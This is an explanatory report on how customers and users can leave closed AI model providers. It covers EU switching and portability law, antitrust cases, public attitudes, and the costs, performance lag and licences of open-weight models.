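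The burst lasted only weeks, but Claude kept its new users. Its share of daily use among chatbot apps in the United States rose from 1.5% in January to 13.1% in April, while ChatGPT's fell from 45.3% to 38.1%. The boycott doesn't explain all of this change, because ChatGPT was already losing share. Apptopia reports that ChatGPT had held almost 52% the previous September, and that March was its fourth monthly fall in a row. At its average rate of decline from September to January, ChatGPT would have lost about 5 points from January to April. That leaves roughly 2 points for the boycott and everything else that happened that spring.

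ChatGPT's total use kept growing. In September it reached a record of about 61 billion web and app sessions, more than 81% of all sessions on six leading chatbots, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). QuitGPT was still campaigning in June, when Caswell described it as youth-led in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (2026).

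The episode counts against the idea that individuals are locked in, since at least hundreds of thousands of people were able to change chatbots over a weekend once they had a reason to. But the people who switched to Claude objected to what one company had done, and they moved to another closed model, whose provider has the same power to alter or withdraw it. A boycott of this kind can discipline a provider without threatening closed provision.

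### People who run their own models

Opposition to closed provision itself has an older source in the free-software movement, which holds that users should be able to run, study, change and share the programs they use. Its founder, Richard Stallman, applied this to online services in *Who Does That Server Really Serve?* (2010). He argued that a program with secret source code already takes control from its users, because they can't check or change what it does. When the program runs on someone else's server, they don't even have a copy, they have to hand over their data, and the operator can replace the program at any moment. Stallman compared this to software with spyware and a back door built in.

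He didn't think publishing the server's source code would solve the problem, because the operator would still decide what ran on it. He advised people to do their own computing on their own machines with free software. He exempted activities that are shared by nature, such as editing an online encyclopedia.

Drafting a letter is plainly the user's own computing, so a letting agency that rents Claude to draft letters fails Stallman's test. It would also fail if it rented an open-weight model from a hosting company. Stallman's argument is about control, but it does not address how much control is worth to someone who would never use it. Most letting agents will not study a model's weights, though they may benefit if other people do, and they would certainly notice if the model changed.

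Some people follow the advice anyway. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. From 52,518 posts made between March 2023 and January 2025, they closely read about 130 of the most discussed, including 55 on openness and reasons for adopting open models.

Members repeatedly mentioned reliability and privacy. One complained that unannounced changes to an API had broken their work, and another used a model in therapy and had to keep patients' data private. Some resented the safety filters on closed models, which one compared to "a dull knife that can't cut". Members also liked being able to experiment without paying for each use. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home had cost $20 in electricity and would have cost $400 through the cheapest API.

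But that calculation leaves out the price of the computer. If the machine cost $4,000, its owner would have to process about 84 billion tokens before the savings paid for it. Another member calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to be cheaper than OpenAI's models. Hardware was one of the main reasons members gave up and went back to closed models, especially for very long inputs. Others disliked the installation, which one called "a usability nightmare", or found open models weaker in languages other than English. Open models have improved a great deal since January 2025, so the complaints about quality may be more out of date than those about hardware.

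Most surprisingly, although some members insisted that a model without its training data and code isn't open source, many were content with any weights they could use and thought Meta deserved thanks for releasing its own. They knew companies release weights for commercial reasons and didn't mind, so long as the releases continued. Because the forum attracts enthusiasts, it isn't evidence of how common these views are elsewhere. But if enthusiasts rent closed models for demanding work, people with no interest in computers are unlikely to refuse them on principle.

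### Objecting and using it anyway

Many people who dislike an arrangement neither protest nor leave. *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation* (Draper and Turow, 2019) explains this behavior in people who want to control what companies know about them online but feel unable to. Giving up is then a reasonable response, because one person's effort achieves little and the services are hard to do without.

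In a 2015 survey of 1,506 Americans by Turow, Hennessy and Draper, most respondents rejected a discount as a fair exchange for their data. Yet 58% wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and had come to accept that they had little. Respondents who knew more about marketing practices were more likely to be resigned, which is hard to explain if people give up their data out of ignorance.

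Draper and Turow also argue that companies encourage resignation, for example by using jargon or by giving soothing names such as "privacy policy" to documents that permit data sharing. But objections sometimes work, as when Anthropic made Fable 5's hidden restriction visible after complaints.

Polls suggest that many people have the same attitude towards AI. A Pew Research Center report of April 2025 found that 55% of American adults wanted more control over AI in their own lives, and nearly 60% felt they had little or none. At least a tenth of adults must have held both views, and more than half may have. In addition, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% doubted that the government would regulate it effectively.

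AI use has risen even though public trust in it is limited. A March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll found that about a quarter of Americans had never used an AI tool, down from a third a year earlier, but roughly three-quarters trusted AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reports that the app reached this number while public sentiment towards AI was getting worse. However, Gallup's 2025 survey with Bentley University found that 31% of Americans had at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, up from 21% two years before.

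These figures make general approval an unlikely explanation for rising use, but they help much less in distinguishing resignation from indifference. People will tell a pollster they want more control over AI even if they have never thought about it before and won't again. The questions were also about AI in general, including systems that employers and banks apply to people, and not about who should hold a model's weights. A better survey would present Turow's pair of statements to people who use a closed model every day, then offer them an open one that works as well and record who accepts.

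In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. That support may be shallow, but people who feel unable to leave a service can still vote for a law that restrains it. Developers therefore have less political protection when the public is resigned to their services than when it approves of them.

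## What the law offers customers who want to leave

Customers who want to leave an AI provider have to rely mostly on rules written for cloud computing, personal data, monopolies, government purchasing or banks. Most of these rules help customers who choose to leave, but do much less for those whose provider decides to stop serving them.

### The European right to switch

The European Union's Data Act is the most direct attempt to reduce switching costs by law. Its rules on changing provider have applied since 12 September 2025. They cover "data processing services" (roughly, cloud services) sold to customers in the EU, wherever the provider is based.

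Under the EU's Data Act, a contract must let the customer start a move on no more than two months' notice. The provider then has 30 days to complete its part, and must keep the service running and give reasonable help in the meantime. A provider that can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible may take up to seven months. The customer can also extend the period once, for as long as it thinks it needs. Afterwards, the customer has at least 30 more days to collect its data before the provider erases it. If a firm gave two months' notice on 1 March 2027 and neither side extended the period, the move would finish by 31 May and the firm could retrieve its data until at least 30 June.

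A provider may currently charge a departing customer no more than its own costs for the switch, and from 12 January 2027 it may not charge for the switch at all. Nordqvist (2026), in *EU cloud switching fees end in January*, points out that customers may still have to pay ordinary service fees, charges for moving data between two services used in parallel, and their own migration costs. Google, Amazon and Microsoft stopped charging departing cloud customers for data transfer in early 2024, soon after the Act became law, so this part of the Act has probably had some effect.

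Transfer fees were never much of an obstacle for users of language models, though, because text takes up little space. In the earlier worked example, the letting-software firm sent and received 2.4 billion tokens a month, or about 10 gigabytes. Three years of logs would total roughly 350 gigabytes. At 9 cents per gigabyte, a common list price for moving data out of a cloud, the firm would pay about $31 to transfer them. The whole move would cost $200,000 in that example, nearly all of it for rewriting and retesting.

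The Act does little about those larger costs. Only providers of basic infrastructure, such as rented servers, have to help a customer achieve "functional equivalence", meaning that the new service gives comparable results for the features both services share. Other providers must offer open interfaces free of charge and export the customer's data in a common machine-readable format, but no provider has to make a prompt written for Claude work on GPT.

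### Whether a rented model counts

The Act doesn't mention AI models. It defines a data processing service as one that lets customers draw on shared computing power over a network whenever they need it, with minimal effort from the provider. The computing power must also be "configurable, scalable and elastic".

*The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, by the Maltese technology lawyer Ian Gauci, argues that a model sold through a metered API fits this definition because the customer is in substance buying computing. Gauci thinks the case is even stronger for models sold through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, since the underlying cloud is already covered. An ordinary chatbot subscription probably falls outside the definition. The European Commission's guidance of January 2026 excludes music streaming because the customer pays for music, not configurable computing, and a chatbot user similarly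 pays for answers. Business chatbots, with workspaces and storage rules that the customer manages, lie somewhere in between.

This is one lawyer's reading, and the Commission's guidance isn't binding. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes the definition as contested, because a court could look at either the infrastructure behind a service or what the customer receives. If the court looked at what the customer receives, a company that sells drafted letters might fall outside the rules even though it runs on thousands of chips.

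Services built mostly to one customer's specification are exempt from several of the duties, and non-production versions offered for testing for a limited time are exempt from all of them. AI developers often sell new models as "previews" for months. A developer that wanted to avoid the switching rules might claim that a preview is a test version, but the claim would look weak if thousands of businesses were paying full price for the preview.

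### One firm's exit

Suppose the letting-software firm is based in Dublin and leaves a closed model it has used for three years. The Act entitles it to its *exportable data*, which means the inputs, outputs and metadata generated, directly or indirectly, by its use of the service. The definition excludes the provider's trade secrets and anything protected by the provider's intellectual property rights. The table shows how this definition applies to what the firm has built up.

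| Item | Can the firm demand a copy? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, logs and stored conversations | Yes | Inputs and outputs |
| The 5,000 letters it supplied for fine-tuning | Yes | Inputs |
| Embeddings of its old letters | Yes | Outputs, though another model can't use them |
| The fine-tuned weights | Almost certainly not | The provider's trade secrets |
| Hidden reasoning from unfinished jobs | Doubtful | Outputs, but the provider can plead trade secrecy |

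The first two rows should be uncontroversial. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, for example, already let customers keep all rights to their inputs and own their outputs. But customers can't always use the outputs they own freely, since some providers' terms ban using them to develop competing models.

The firm might instead argue that the fine-tuned version is one of its "digital assets", such as applications and settings, which the Act also lets customers take with them. However, the Act covers only assets that the customer has a right to use independently of the contract it is ending, and the firm's right to the fine-tuned version comes from that contract. Providers also don't have to hand over assets that are trade secrets. Gauci concludes that the Act gives customers no way to obtain model weights.

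Fine-tuning often produces a small separate file of changes to the original weights, and the firm could argue that its own letters shaped that file. Even if the firm won that argument, the file would be of little use, because the changes fit only the model they were made for, which the firm can't take. If the firm had instead fine-tuned an open-weight model at a hosting company, the file would be valuable, because another host could load it onto an identical copy of the model.

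The law is hardest to apply to a model's hidden reasoning. The firm paid for the reasoning tokens, and the model produced them in response to the firm's requests, so they look like outputs. A provider may withhold data about the internal functioning of its service if releasing it would endanger trade secrets, but only if withholding it doesn't "impede or delay" the switch. The provider would argue that the reasoning would help rivals distill its model, and the firm would argue that it can't continue a three-week job elsewhere without the reasoning. The provider might also export all of the reasoning as encrypted text, which the firm couldn't use.

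The transition period may give the firm more practical help. The old service has to keep running during the notice and the move, so the firm can let its long jobs finish there and start new ones with the new provider. Over three months, very few jobs would need to move halfway through.

All of these rights begin when the customer decides to switch. The Act sets no comparable minimum notice for a provider that withdraws a model. Windsurf, the programming tool, had less than five days' warning before Anthropic cut off its access, and the users of Claude Fable 5 had none. Even in Europe, the right to an orderly three-month transition would not have kept either service running.

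### Amendments under negotiation

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the Data Act as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* explains that custom-made services and smaller companies' services would be exempt from most of the switching rules under contracts signed before 12 September 2025, because renegotiating old contracts could be costly. Infrastructure services would not be exempt, and the ban on switching charges would still apply to everyone.

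The EU's member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They must still negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing rules apply for now (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). A draft opinion for the Parliament's legal affairs committee (2026) warns that broad exemptions could weaken portability rights and fragment the rules on switching providers.

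The exemptions would change very little for closed frontier models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are too large to count as smaller providers, they sell mostly standard services, and contracts signed since September 2025 wouldn't qualify. A smaller European developer might qualify, which would make leaving it slightly harder than leaving its American competitors.

Another proposed change could cost AI customers more. The Council's draft would state expressly that providers may include proportionate early-termination penalties in fixed-term contracts. At present, only the Act's preamble acknowledges such penalties. Suppose the letting-software firm had promised to spend $480,000 over a year in return for a discount, and left after six months. A penalty of a quarter of the remaining $240,000 would be $60,000. The Act would allow that penalty if a court found it proportionate, even though it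 would ban a $31 transfer fee. Greenberg Traurig adds that neither the Commission nor the Council has settled whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or can only insist on moving its data.

### Portability for individuals

A person with a chatbot subscription probably can't use the Data Act's switching rules, but has had a separate right since 2018 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 20 lets people get the personal data they have provided to a company in a structured, machine-readable format and pass it to another company. This right covers data processed by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract. The company normally has a month to respond and can't charge a fee. It has to send the data directly to the new company only if that is technically feasible.

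European data protection authorities read "provided" to include data a company observes as someone uses its service, but not what it infers from that data. The right to data portability therefore covers a message telling ChatGPT about an allergy. It probably doesn't cover a conclusion the assistant draws from two hundred conversations, such as that the user is anxious about cooking, although the user can ask to see that conclusion under the separate right of access. This means the right is least likely to cover the part of an assistant's memory that is hardest to rebuild. The new company also has no duty to import any of the data.

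Compliance was uneven in the GDPR's early years. Janis Wong and Tristan Henderson made 230 portability requests for a 2019 study and received data in many different formats, some of which did not meet the regulation's requirements. The main chatbots now offer exports to users everywhere, so it is hard to say how much of this is due to the GDPR.

Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues (2025), in *Data Portability Revisited*, argue that copying data from one company to another is too modest a goal, because companies still hold the data before and after the transfer. They propose that people keep their data in a personal store they control and let applications run on top of it. Co-author Paulius Jurcys co-founded Prifina, a company in this field. With chatbots, a new assistant could read the same memories as the old one from the first day. Assistants would also need to write what they learn back into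 the store in a form that rivals can read, and a provider that benefits from lock-in has little reason to do that voluntarily.

### Investigations of partnerships and clouds

Competition authorities can order a company to change how it treats all its customers, but they usually have to prove harm first, which takes years. So far they have mostly studied the market for AI models.

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Using internal documents the companies had to supply, they found that the cloud companies had gained financial stakes, rights to be consulted and some exclusive rights. The AI developers had also promised to spend a large part of the money on their investors' clouds. Staff warned that such deals could limit other companies' access to chips and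 engineers, make it more expensive for the developers to switch clouds, and give the investors confidential information about competitors. Staff didn't conclude that any of the partnerships was illegal or order any changes.

In the EU, the Digital Markets Act imposes duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that businesses need to reach their customers. The Act has no category for AI models, but it does cover cloud computing. On 18 November 2025, the Commission opened two investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as gatekeepers even though they fall short of the usual numerical thresholds. It aimed to finish these in about a year. It is unconfirmed whether the Commission has designated either cloud. A third investigation concerns whether the Act's duties suit cloud services, given problems such as poor interoperability and bundling. Designating either cloud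 as a gatekeeper would matter to AI customers who buy models through it, but would not bind Anthropic or OpenAI when they sell directly.

### When a provider may refuse a customer

In most countries a company can choose its customers. American courts usually let even monopolists do so. The Supreme Court reasoned in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that forcing monopolists to share with competitors reduces the incentive to invest, requires judges to set prices and terms, and may help competitors collude.

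The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell lift tickets to that rival even at full retail price. Because the company gave up profitable sales for no good business reason, the jury could infer that it wanted to destroy its competitor.

Windsurf's case is only partly similar. Anthropic also ended a paying relationship after a rival planned to buy Windsurf, but Anthropic said it was short of computing power. If so, it could sell the same capacity to another customer and lost nothing by refusing Windsurf. Windsurf could also buy other companies' models and get some Claude capacity from other hosts.

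An American plaintiff must also show monopoly power, which courts rarely find below half the market. European courts presume dominance at a lasting share of 50%. Menlo estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of American enterprises' API spending, which makes market power a more serious question than it was in 2025. But a court might define the market more broadly, and Anthropic's share, which rose from 40% in one year, could fall as quickly.

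European law may be more favourable to excluded customers. Under the 1998 *Bronner* judgment, about a newspaper that wanted to use a rival's home-delivery network, a dominant company must normally share a facility only if competitors cannot do without it. No single language model meets that test while close substitutes exist. But in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice limited the rule in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps in cars. Google had refused to make it work with an app for finding charging points. The court held that when a dominant company has built a platform for others to use, refusing access can be unlawful even if the platform isn't indispensable.

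Model APIs are meant for outside developers to build on, so if a dominant provider cut off a programming tool, the tool's maker could rely on this judgment. The provider could still defend the refusal with a genuine technical or security reason. Limiting Claude Mythos to approved cybersecurity customers would be easier to defend than refusing an ordinary programming model to a competitor.

### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

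The clearest dispute over access to AI so far concerns WhatsApp. In October 2025, Meta changed its terms for businesses using the service to ban general-purpose chatbots. The ban applied from 15 January 2026 to chatbots already on WhatsApp. Meta's own assistant stayed, while OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT, which it said more than 50 million people had used there, and Microsoft withdrew Copilot. Meta argued that the chatbots strained a system it had designed for businesses to talk to their customers.

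In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend its ban on rival chatbots on WhatsApp while the authority continued investigating how Meta had built its own assistant into the app. Brazil's authority issued a similar order in January 2026. The European Commission opened its own case in December 2025, covering the rest of the European Economic Area, and told Meta in February 2026 that it intended to impose temporary measures. In March, Meta offered to let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp in Europe for twelve months, for a fee. The final outcome of the EU case is unconfirmed.

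The Italian order came about two months after Meta announced the new terms, so competition law can sometimes move about as fast as the AI market. The order was possible because the facts were unusually simple. WhatsApp had an established position, the excluded chatbots were already using it, and Meta had a competing product. The order benefited developers of closed models, which gained another way to reach users. It helped people who wanted to leave ChatGPT only by making it easier to find an alternative inside an app they already used.

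### Governments and banks as customers

A large buyer can write the protection it wants into the contract. In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-22 on buying AI. It directs agencies to guard against vendor lock-in by asking for portable data and models, knowledge transfer to their staff, clear licensing and transparent prices. Agencies must also stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. The memorandum covers contracts from solicitations issued since autumn 2025 and renewals of older contracts, but not national security systems.

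Agencies can realistically demand portable data, and it would have helped those that President Trump told in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products. "Model portability" is harder to get. An agency can insist on it when it pays a contractor to build a model, but no leading closed developer offers its weights to ordinary agencies, so the agency would have to give up either the clause or the model. How often agencies have obtained these terms is unconfirmed. The one-dollar offers for ChatGPT and Claude began in August 2025, before the rules took effect.

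Financial firms in the EU face stricter requirements. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required them to have a tested exit plan for any outside technology that supports a critical or important function. A bank that uses Claude to help decide on loans therefore needs to know how it would continue without Claude. This duty applies regardless of the supplier's size and may be the nearest thing in law to a requirement for a second model.

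European supervisors also oversee the suppliers on which the financial system depends. Their first list of critical suppliers, published on 18 November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The supervisors can inspect the listed companies and recommend changes. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon, the supervisors can examine Amazon's data centres, but they have no such power over Anthropic, which decides when to retire the model.

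The United Kingdom has had a similar system since January 2025, under which the Treasury names the critical suppliers. A year later the Treasury had named none, and a parliamentary committee urged it to designate the main AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

### Compulsory access and the Bell decree

The most drastic remedy is to make a company share its technology. The best-studied example is the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, which made its own equipment through a subsidiary, Western Electric. The US government sued in 1949 to separate the two. In a January 1956 settlement, Bell kept Western Electric but agreed to license all of its roughly 7,800 existing patents free of charge and to stay out of businesses other than telecommunications.

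In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) measured how much other companies built on Bell's patents. A new patent cites the earlier ones it builds on, so they counted other companies' citations to Bell's patents. They compared these with citations to patents of the same age and technical field that had been cited about as often before the lawsuit. After 1956, citations to Bell's patents rose by about 17% relative to the comparison patents, and young and small companies accounted for most of the increase.

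All of the gain came from outside telecommunications. Other companies could now use Bell's inventions for free, but this didn't help newcomers in telephone equipment because they still couldn't sell to Bell's telephone companies, which kept buying from Western Electric.

The remedy worked elsewhere because Bell's patents had already made each invention public, so engineers at other companies needed only permission to use it. But if a court made OpenAI license every patent it owns, a competitor could legally use some methods but would still lack the weights, training data and unpublished techniques behind OpenAI's closed models, which the company keeps as trade secrets.

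A court could instead order a developer to hand over its model's weights to a competitor. But the Bell case took seven years, and a frontier model leads the market for only months, so the competitor might receive an outdated model. An order covering future models would avoid this, but it would let rivals use each new model without paying for its training, and the developer might then stop investing. Bell could afford to give away its patents because it still had a protected income from telephone calls. A court also couldn't undo the transfer if the recipient let the weights leak.

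Courts and regulators have forced companies to share secret information before. In 2004, the European Commission ordered Microsoft to disclose how its server software communicated with Windows. It later fined Microsoft €899 million, subsequently cut to €860 million, for charging unreasonable prices for the information until late 2007. In September 2025, an American judge ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors and barred exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or Gemini app. Google has appealed.

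For AI models, the nearest equivalent would be an order to keep selling API access to competitors on the same terms as to everyone else. Cursor would have benefited from one in 2026. The developer would keep its weights and its income, so the order would discourage investment less than compulsory transfer would. But the product changes every few months, and a judge would have to decide whether each price rise, capacity limit and new safeguard was a disguised refusal to sell. The Supreme Court wanted to avoid that kind of supervision in *Trinko*.

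## What open-weight models change and what they leave in place

Courts would struggle to make a developer hand over its weights, but some developers publish theirs. A customer who can download a good enough model has an alternative that no closed provider controls. Its value depends on how well the model performs, what it costs to run, and what else the customer was buying from the closed provider.

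### What a downloadable copy changes

Open weights limit what a closed provider can charge because many hosts can compete to run the same substitute. In the earlier example, Anthropic could charge the letting-software firm up to about $34,000 a month for Claude Fable 5 before the firm gained by moving to Kimi K3. That is roughly twice what the firm would pay for Kimi K3. If competition among hosts halved the price of Kimi K3, the limit would fall to about $25,000, and the firm might get a better price from Anthropic without leaving. A weak open model puts little pressure on a strong closed one, though, because customers will pay more for better answers.

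Nobody can withdraw or change a downloaded copy, so the firm would also be safe from a shutdown like Fable 5's and could choose when to retest its software. But the model would gradually go out of date. Taboga points out that a model doesn't reflect changes in prices or regulations made after its training ended, so the firm would need a search system to supply current information.

Outsiders can improve an open-weight model without waiting for its developer. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the team behind vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, describes an example. The company Inferact trained a small helper model that guesses several tokens ahead, and Kimi K3 then checks the guesses all at once. On 16 of Nvidia's newest chips, this raised the speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second.

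### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models in months. They take an open model's score, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the time between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai (Zhipu), scored 51 in June 2026, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. When closed models improve quickly, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Claude Fable 5 already scored 60 when GLM-5.2 reached 51.

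Kimi K3 scored 57 on the same index when Moonshot released it on 16 July. Fable 5 had passed that level on 9 June, so Kimi K3 lagged by at least five weeks. Moonshot published the weights 11 days after releasing the model. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American AI leaders and officials had, before Kimi K3, taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

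Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average lag on its own index of general capability at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, before Kimi K3. The more recent results on its *Open-weight models* page concern particular skills, where the lag is longer. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also measured the lag in cybersecurity.

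| Date | Estimate | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | 3 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability | 4 |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| July 2026 | AISI, reported by Clark | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |

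The lag AISI estimated was shorter than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. The estimate came from 70 tests of narrow skills, and the lag was somewhat longer on extended attacks against simulated networks. In July, AISI and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3. They found that it performed significantly below the newest closed models in cybersecurity, despite its high general score (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

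The measured lag between open and closed models depends as much on the choice of test as on the skill being tested. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, or adjust a model until it does well on them. Developers of closed models can do this too, so the difference suggests only that developers of open models benefit more from it. A buyer whose work doesn't resemble any public test should probably expect the longer lag.

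### Amazon's Ergo

Amazon released the weights of Ergo, a model for programming and agents, on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with other open and closed models, partly on tasks from its own businesses, such as retail and chip design. It kept the data for these tasks out of Ergo's training. The table gives some of the scores, all out of 100.

| Test | Ergo (open) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) |
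|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's private software tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| Amazon's private very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 72.6 |
| DeepSWE, public programming tasks | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, public command-line tasks | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| GDPval-AA, public professional tasks | 86.2 | 89.0 | 90.8 | 84.4 |

The open models match the closed ones on DeepSWE and come close on professional tasks, but they fall far behind on Amazon's long private tasks. They are therefore a much weaker substitute for a customer who wants an agent to work unsupervised for hours than for one who wants a single document drafted.

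Ergo beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on all three of Amazon's private tests but on only one of the nine public ones. Kimi's public scores may overstate its ability, or Ergo may be especially well suited to Amazon's kind of work, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

Ergo's main attraction is its price. It cost an average of $1.41 per task on Amazon's software test, a tenth of what Claude Opus 5.5 cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). That puts Opus at about $14. But Ergo failed 34.6% of the tasks and Opus failed 14.7%, and someone has to finish the failed ones. If each failure costs C dollars to put right, the full cost per task is

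Ergo: 1.41 + 0.346 × C

Opus 5.5: 14.10 + 0.147 × C

Ergo and Opus cost the same when C is about $64, or 38 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. Ergo is cheaper when a failed task takes less time than that to repair, and Opus is cheaper when it takes more. The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure at no cost.

Small differences in quality can matter even when both models finish the job. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien ran the same podcast transcript with each model through an agent that finds links and writes a summary. The run cost between $0.21 and $0.35 with Ergo and $1.04 with Opus 5.5. Opus returned 32 verified links to Ergo's 20 and asked before including a personal detail about the guest. Bien preferred Opus for this job despite the higher price, though one run isn't enough to tell how the models usually compare.

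### The hardware that Kimi K3 needs

Few customers could run the strongest open models themselves, because the models are so large. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Its files on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, total 1.56 terabytes, even with most of the weights stored at four bits each.

The whole model has to fit in the memory of the *accelerators*, the specialised chips that do the calculations. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for any one token, but the next token may need different ones, so all of them must be in memory. The table shows how many chips it would take to hold 1.56 terabytes and how many chips people have used or recommended.

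| Accelerator | Memory per chip | Chips to hold the weights | Chips in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 or AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 6 | 8 |
| Nvidia B200 | About 180 GB | 9 | 16 |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 32 |

In practice the numbers are higher, because these chips usually come in machines of eight and the text of every active conversation also takes up memory. vLLM gives the first two configurations. Its launch instructions for Kimi K3 leave out the H100, an older chip, but the cloud company Hyperstack got the model working on four H100 machines, at $64 an hour.

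Newer chips are cheaper for this model. *Running Kimi K3 on B300*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives rental prices of $2.26 to $3.00 per chip per hour, so eight chips would cost between $13,200 and $17,500 a month. The letting-software firm would pay Moonshot roughly the same for the same work, but the rental price doesn't include engineers or a backup machine. For heavy commercial use, Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, according to the cloud company Northflank. Those would cost at least $106,000 a month.

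The firm's machine would also be idle almost all the time. SemiAnalysis measured about 6,100 tokens per second per chip on programming agents, where much of the text is resent from earlier in the conversation. At that rate, eight chips could process about 128 billion tokens a month. The firm needs about 3.5 billion, less than 3% of that. Even if the machine processed letters to tenants at a tenth of that speed, it would be idle nearly three-quarters of the time.

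### Renting from a host

A hosting company solves this by sharing the machine among many customers. SemiAnalysis puts the cost at $0.10 to $0.14 per million tokens when the chips are fully used. The letting-software firm, alone on the same machine, would pay about $4 to $5 per million. Most customers who want a large open model should therefore rent it, unless they have a great deal of work for it or must keep their data on site.

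Customers who use an open-weight model through a hosting company give up some of the control they would have over a downloaded copy. The host handles their text, sets the limits on use and can store the weights less precisely to save money. It can also retire the model. The French developer Mistral hosts GLM-5.2 alongside its own models, and Mistral's *Z.ai GLM 5.2* (2026) lists it as deprecated, with a date of 29 September 2026, and recommends GLM-5.3. Customers who want to keep using GLM-5.2 can look for another host or rent chips and load the weights themselves, neither of which is possible with a retired Claude model, because its weights are closed.

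The firm can get most of the protection cheaply by renting from one host, testing a second and keeping its own copy of the files. Storing the 1.56 terabytes would cost about $31 a month at 2 cents per gigabyte, a typical price for cloud storage. The copy alone wouldn't keep the service running through an outage, but it would prevent anyone from permanently taking the model away.

### Licences that restrict hosts

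Hosts can compete only if the developer lets them. In July 2025, Moonshot asked only that very large commercial users of Kimi K2 display the model's name (Willison, 2026). With Kimi K3, it added that companies selling access to the model must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using it commercially if they and their affiliates together have more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months. Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and China, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

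Z.ai chose a much higher threshold. It published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August 2026 under a licence that requires hosts with combined revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers, within reason. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) notes that the English text doesn't define "affiliates", which adds uncertainty. The consultancy noze writes in *GLM-5.3* that for nearly everyone else the licence works like MIT, a standard licence that lets people do almost anything with the files. Z.ai released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the MIT licence itself. By 2 September people had downloaded it 441,000 times, compared with 94,000 for the larger model.

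| Model | Hosts that need the developer's approval | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Revenue above $20 million | Sign an agreement with Moonshot |
| GLM-5.3 | Revenue above $10 billion | Pass Z.ai's security review |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | None | Nothing beyond the MIT terms |
| Ergo | Revenue above $20 million | Sign an agreement with Amazon |

Forkast reports that Alibaba also wants large commercial users of its Qwen3.8 weights to share their revenue. Brand and Lambert see the leading Chinese developers becoming stricter while Google and Meta adopt Apache 2.0, another permissive licence. Amazon is an exception because its threshold for Ergo is the same as Moonshot's.

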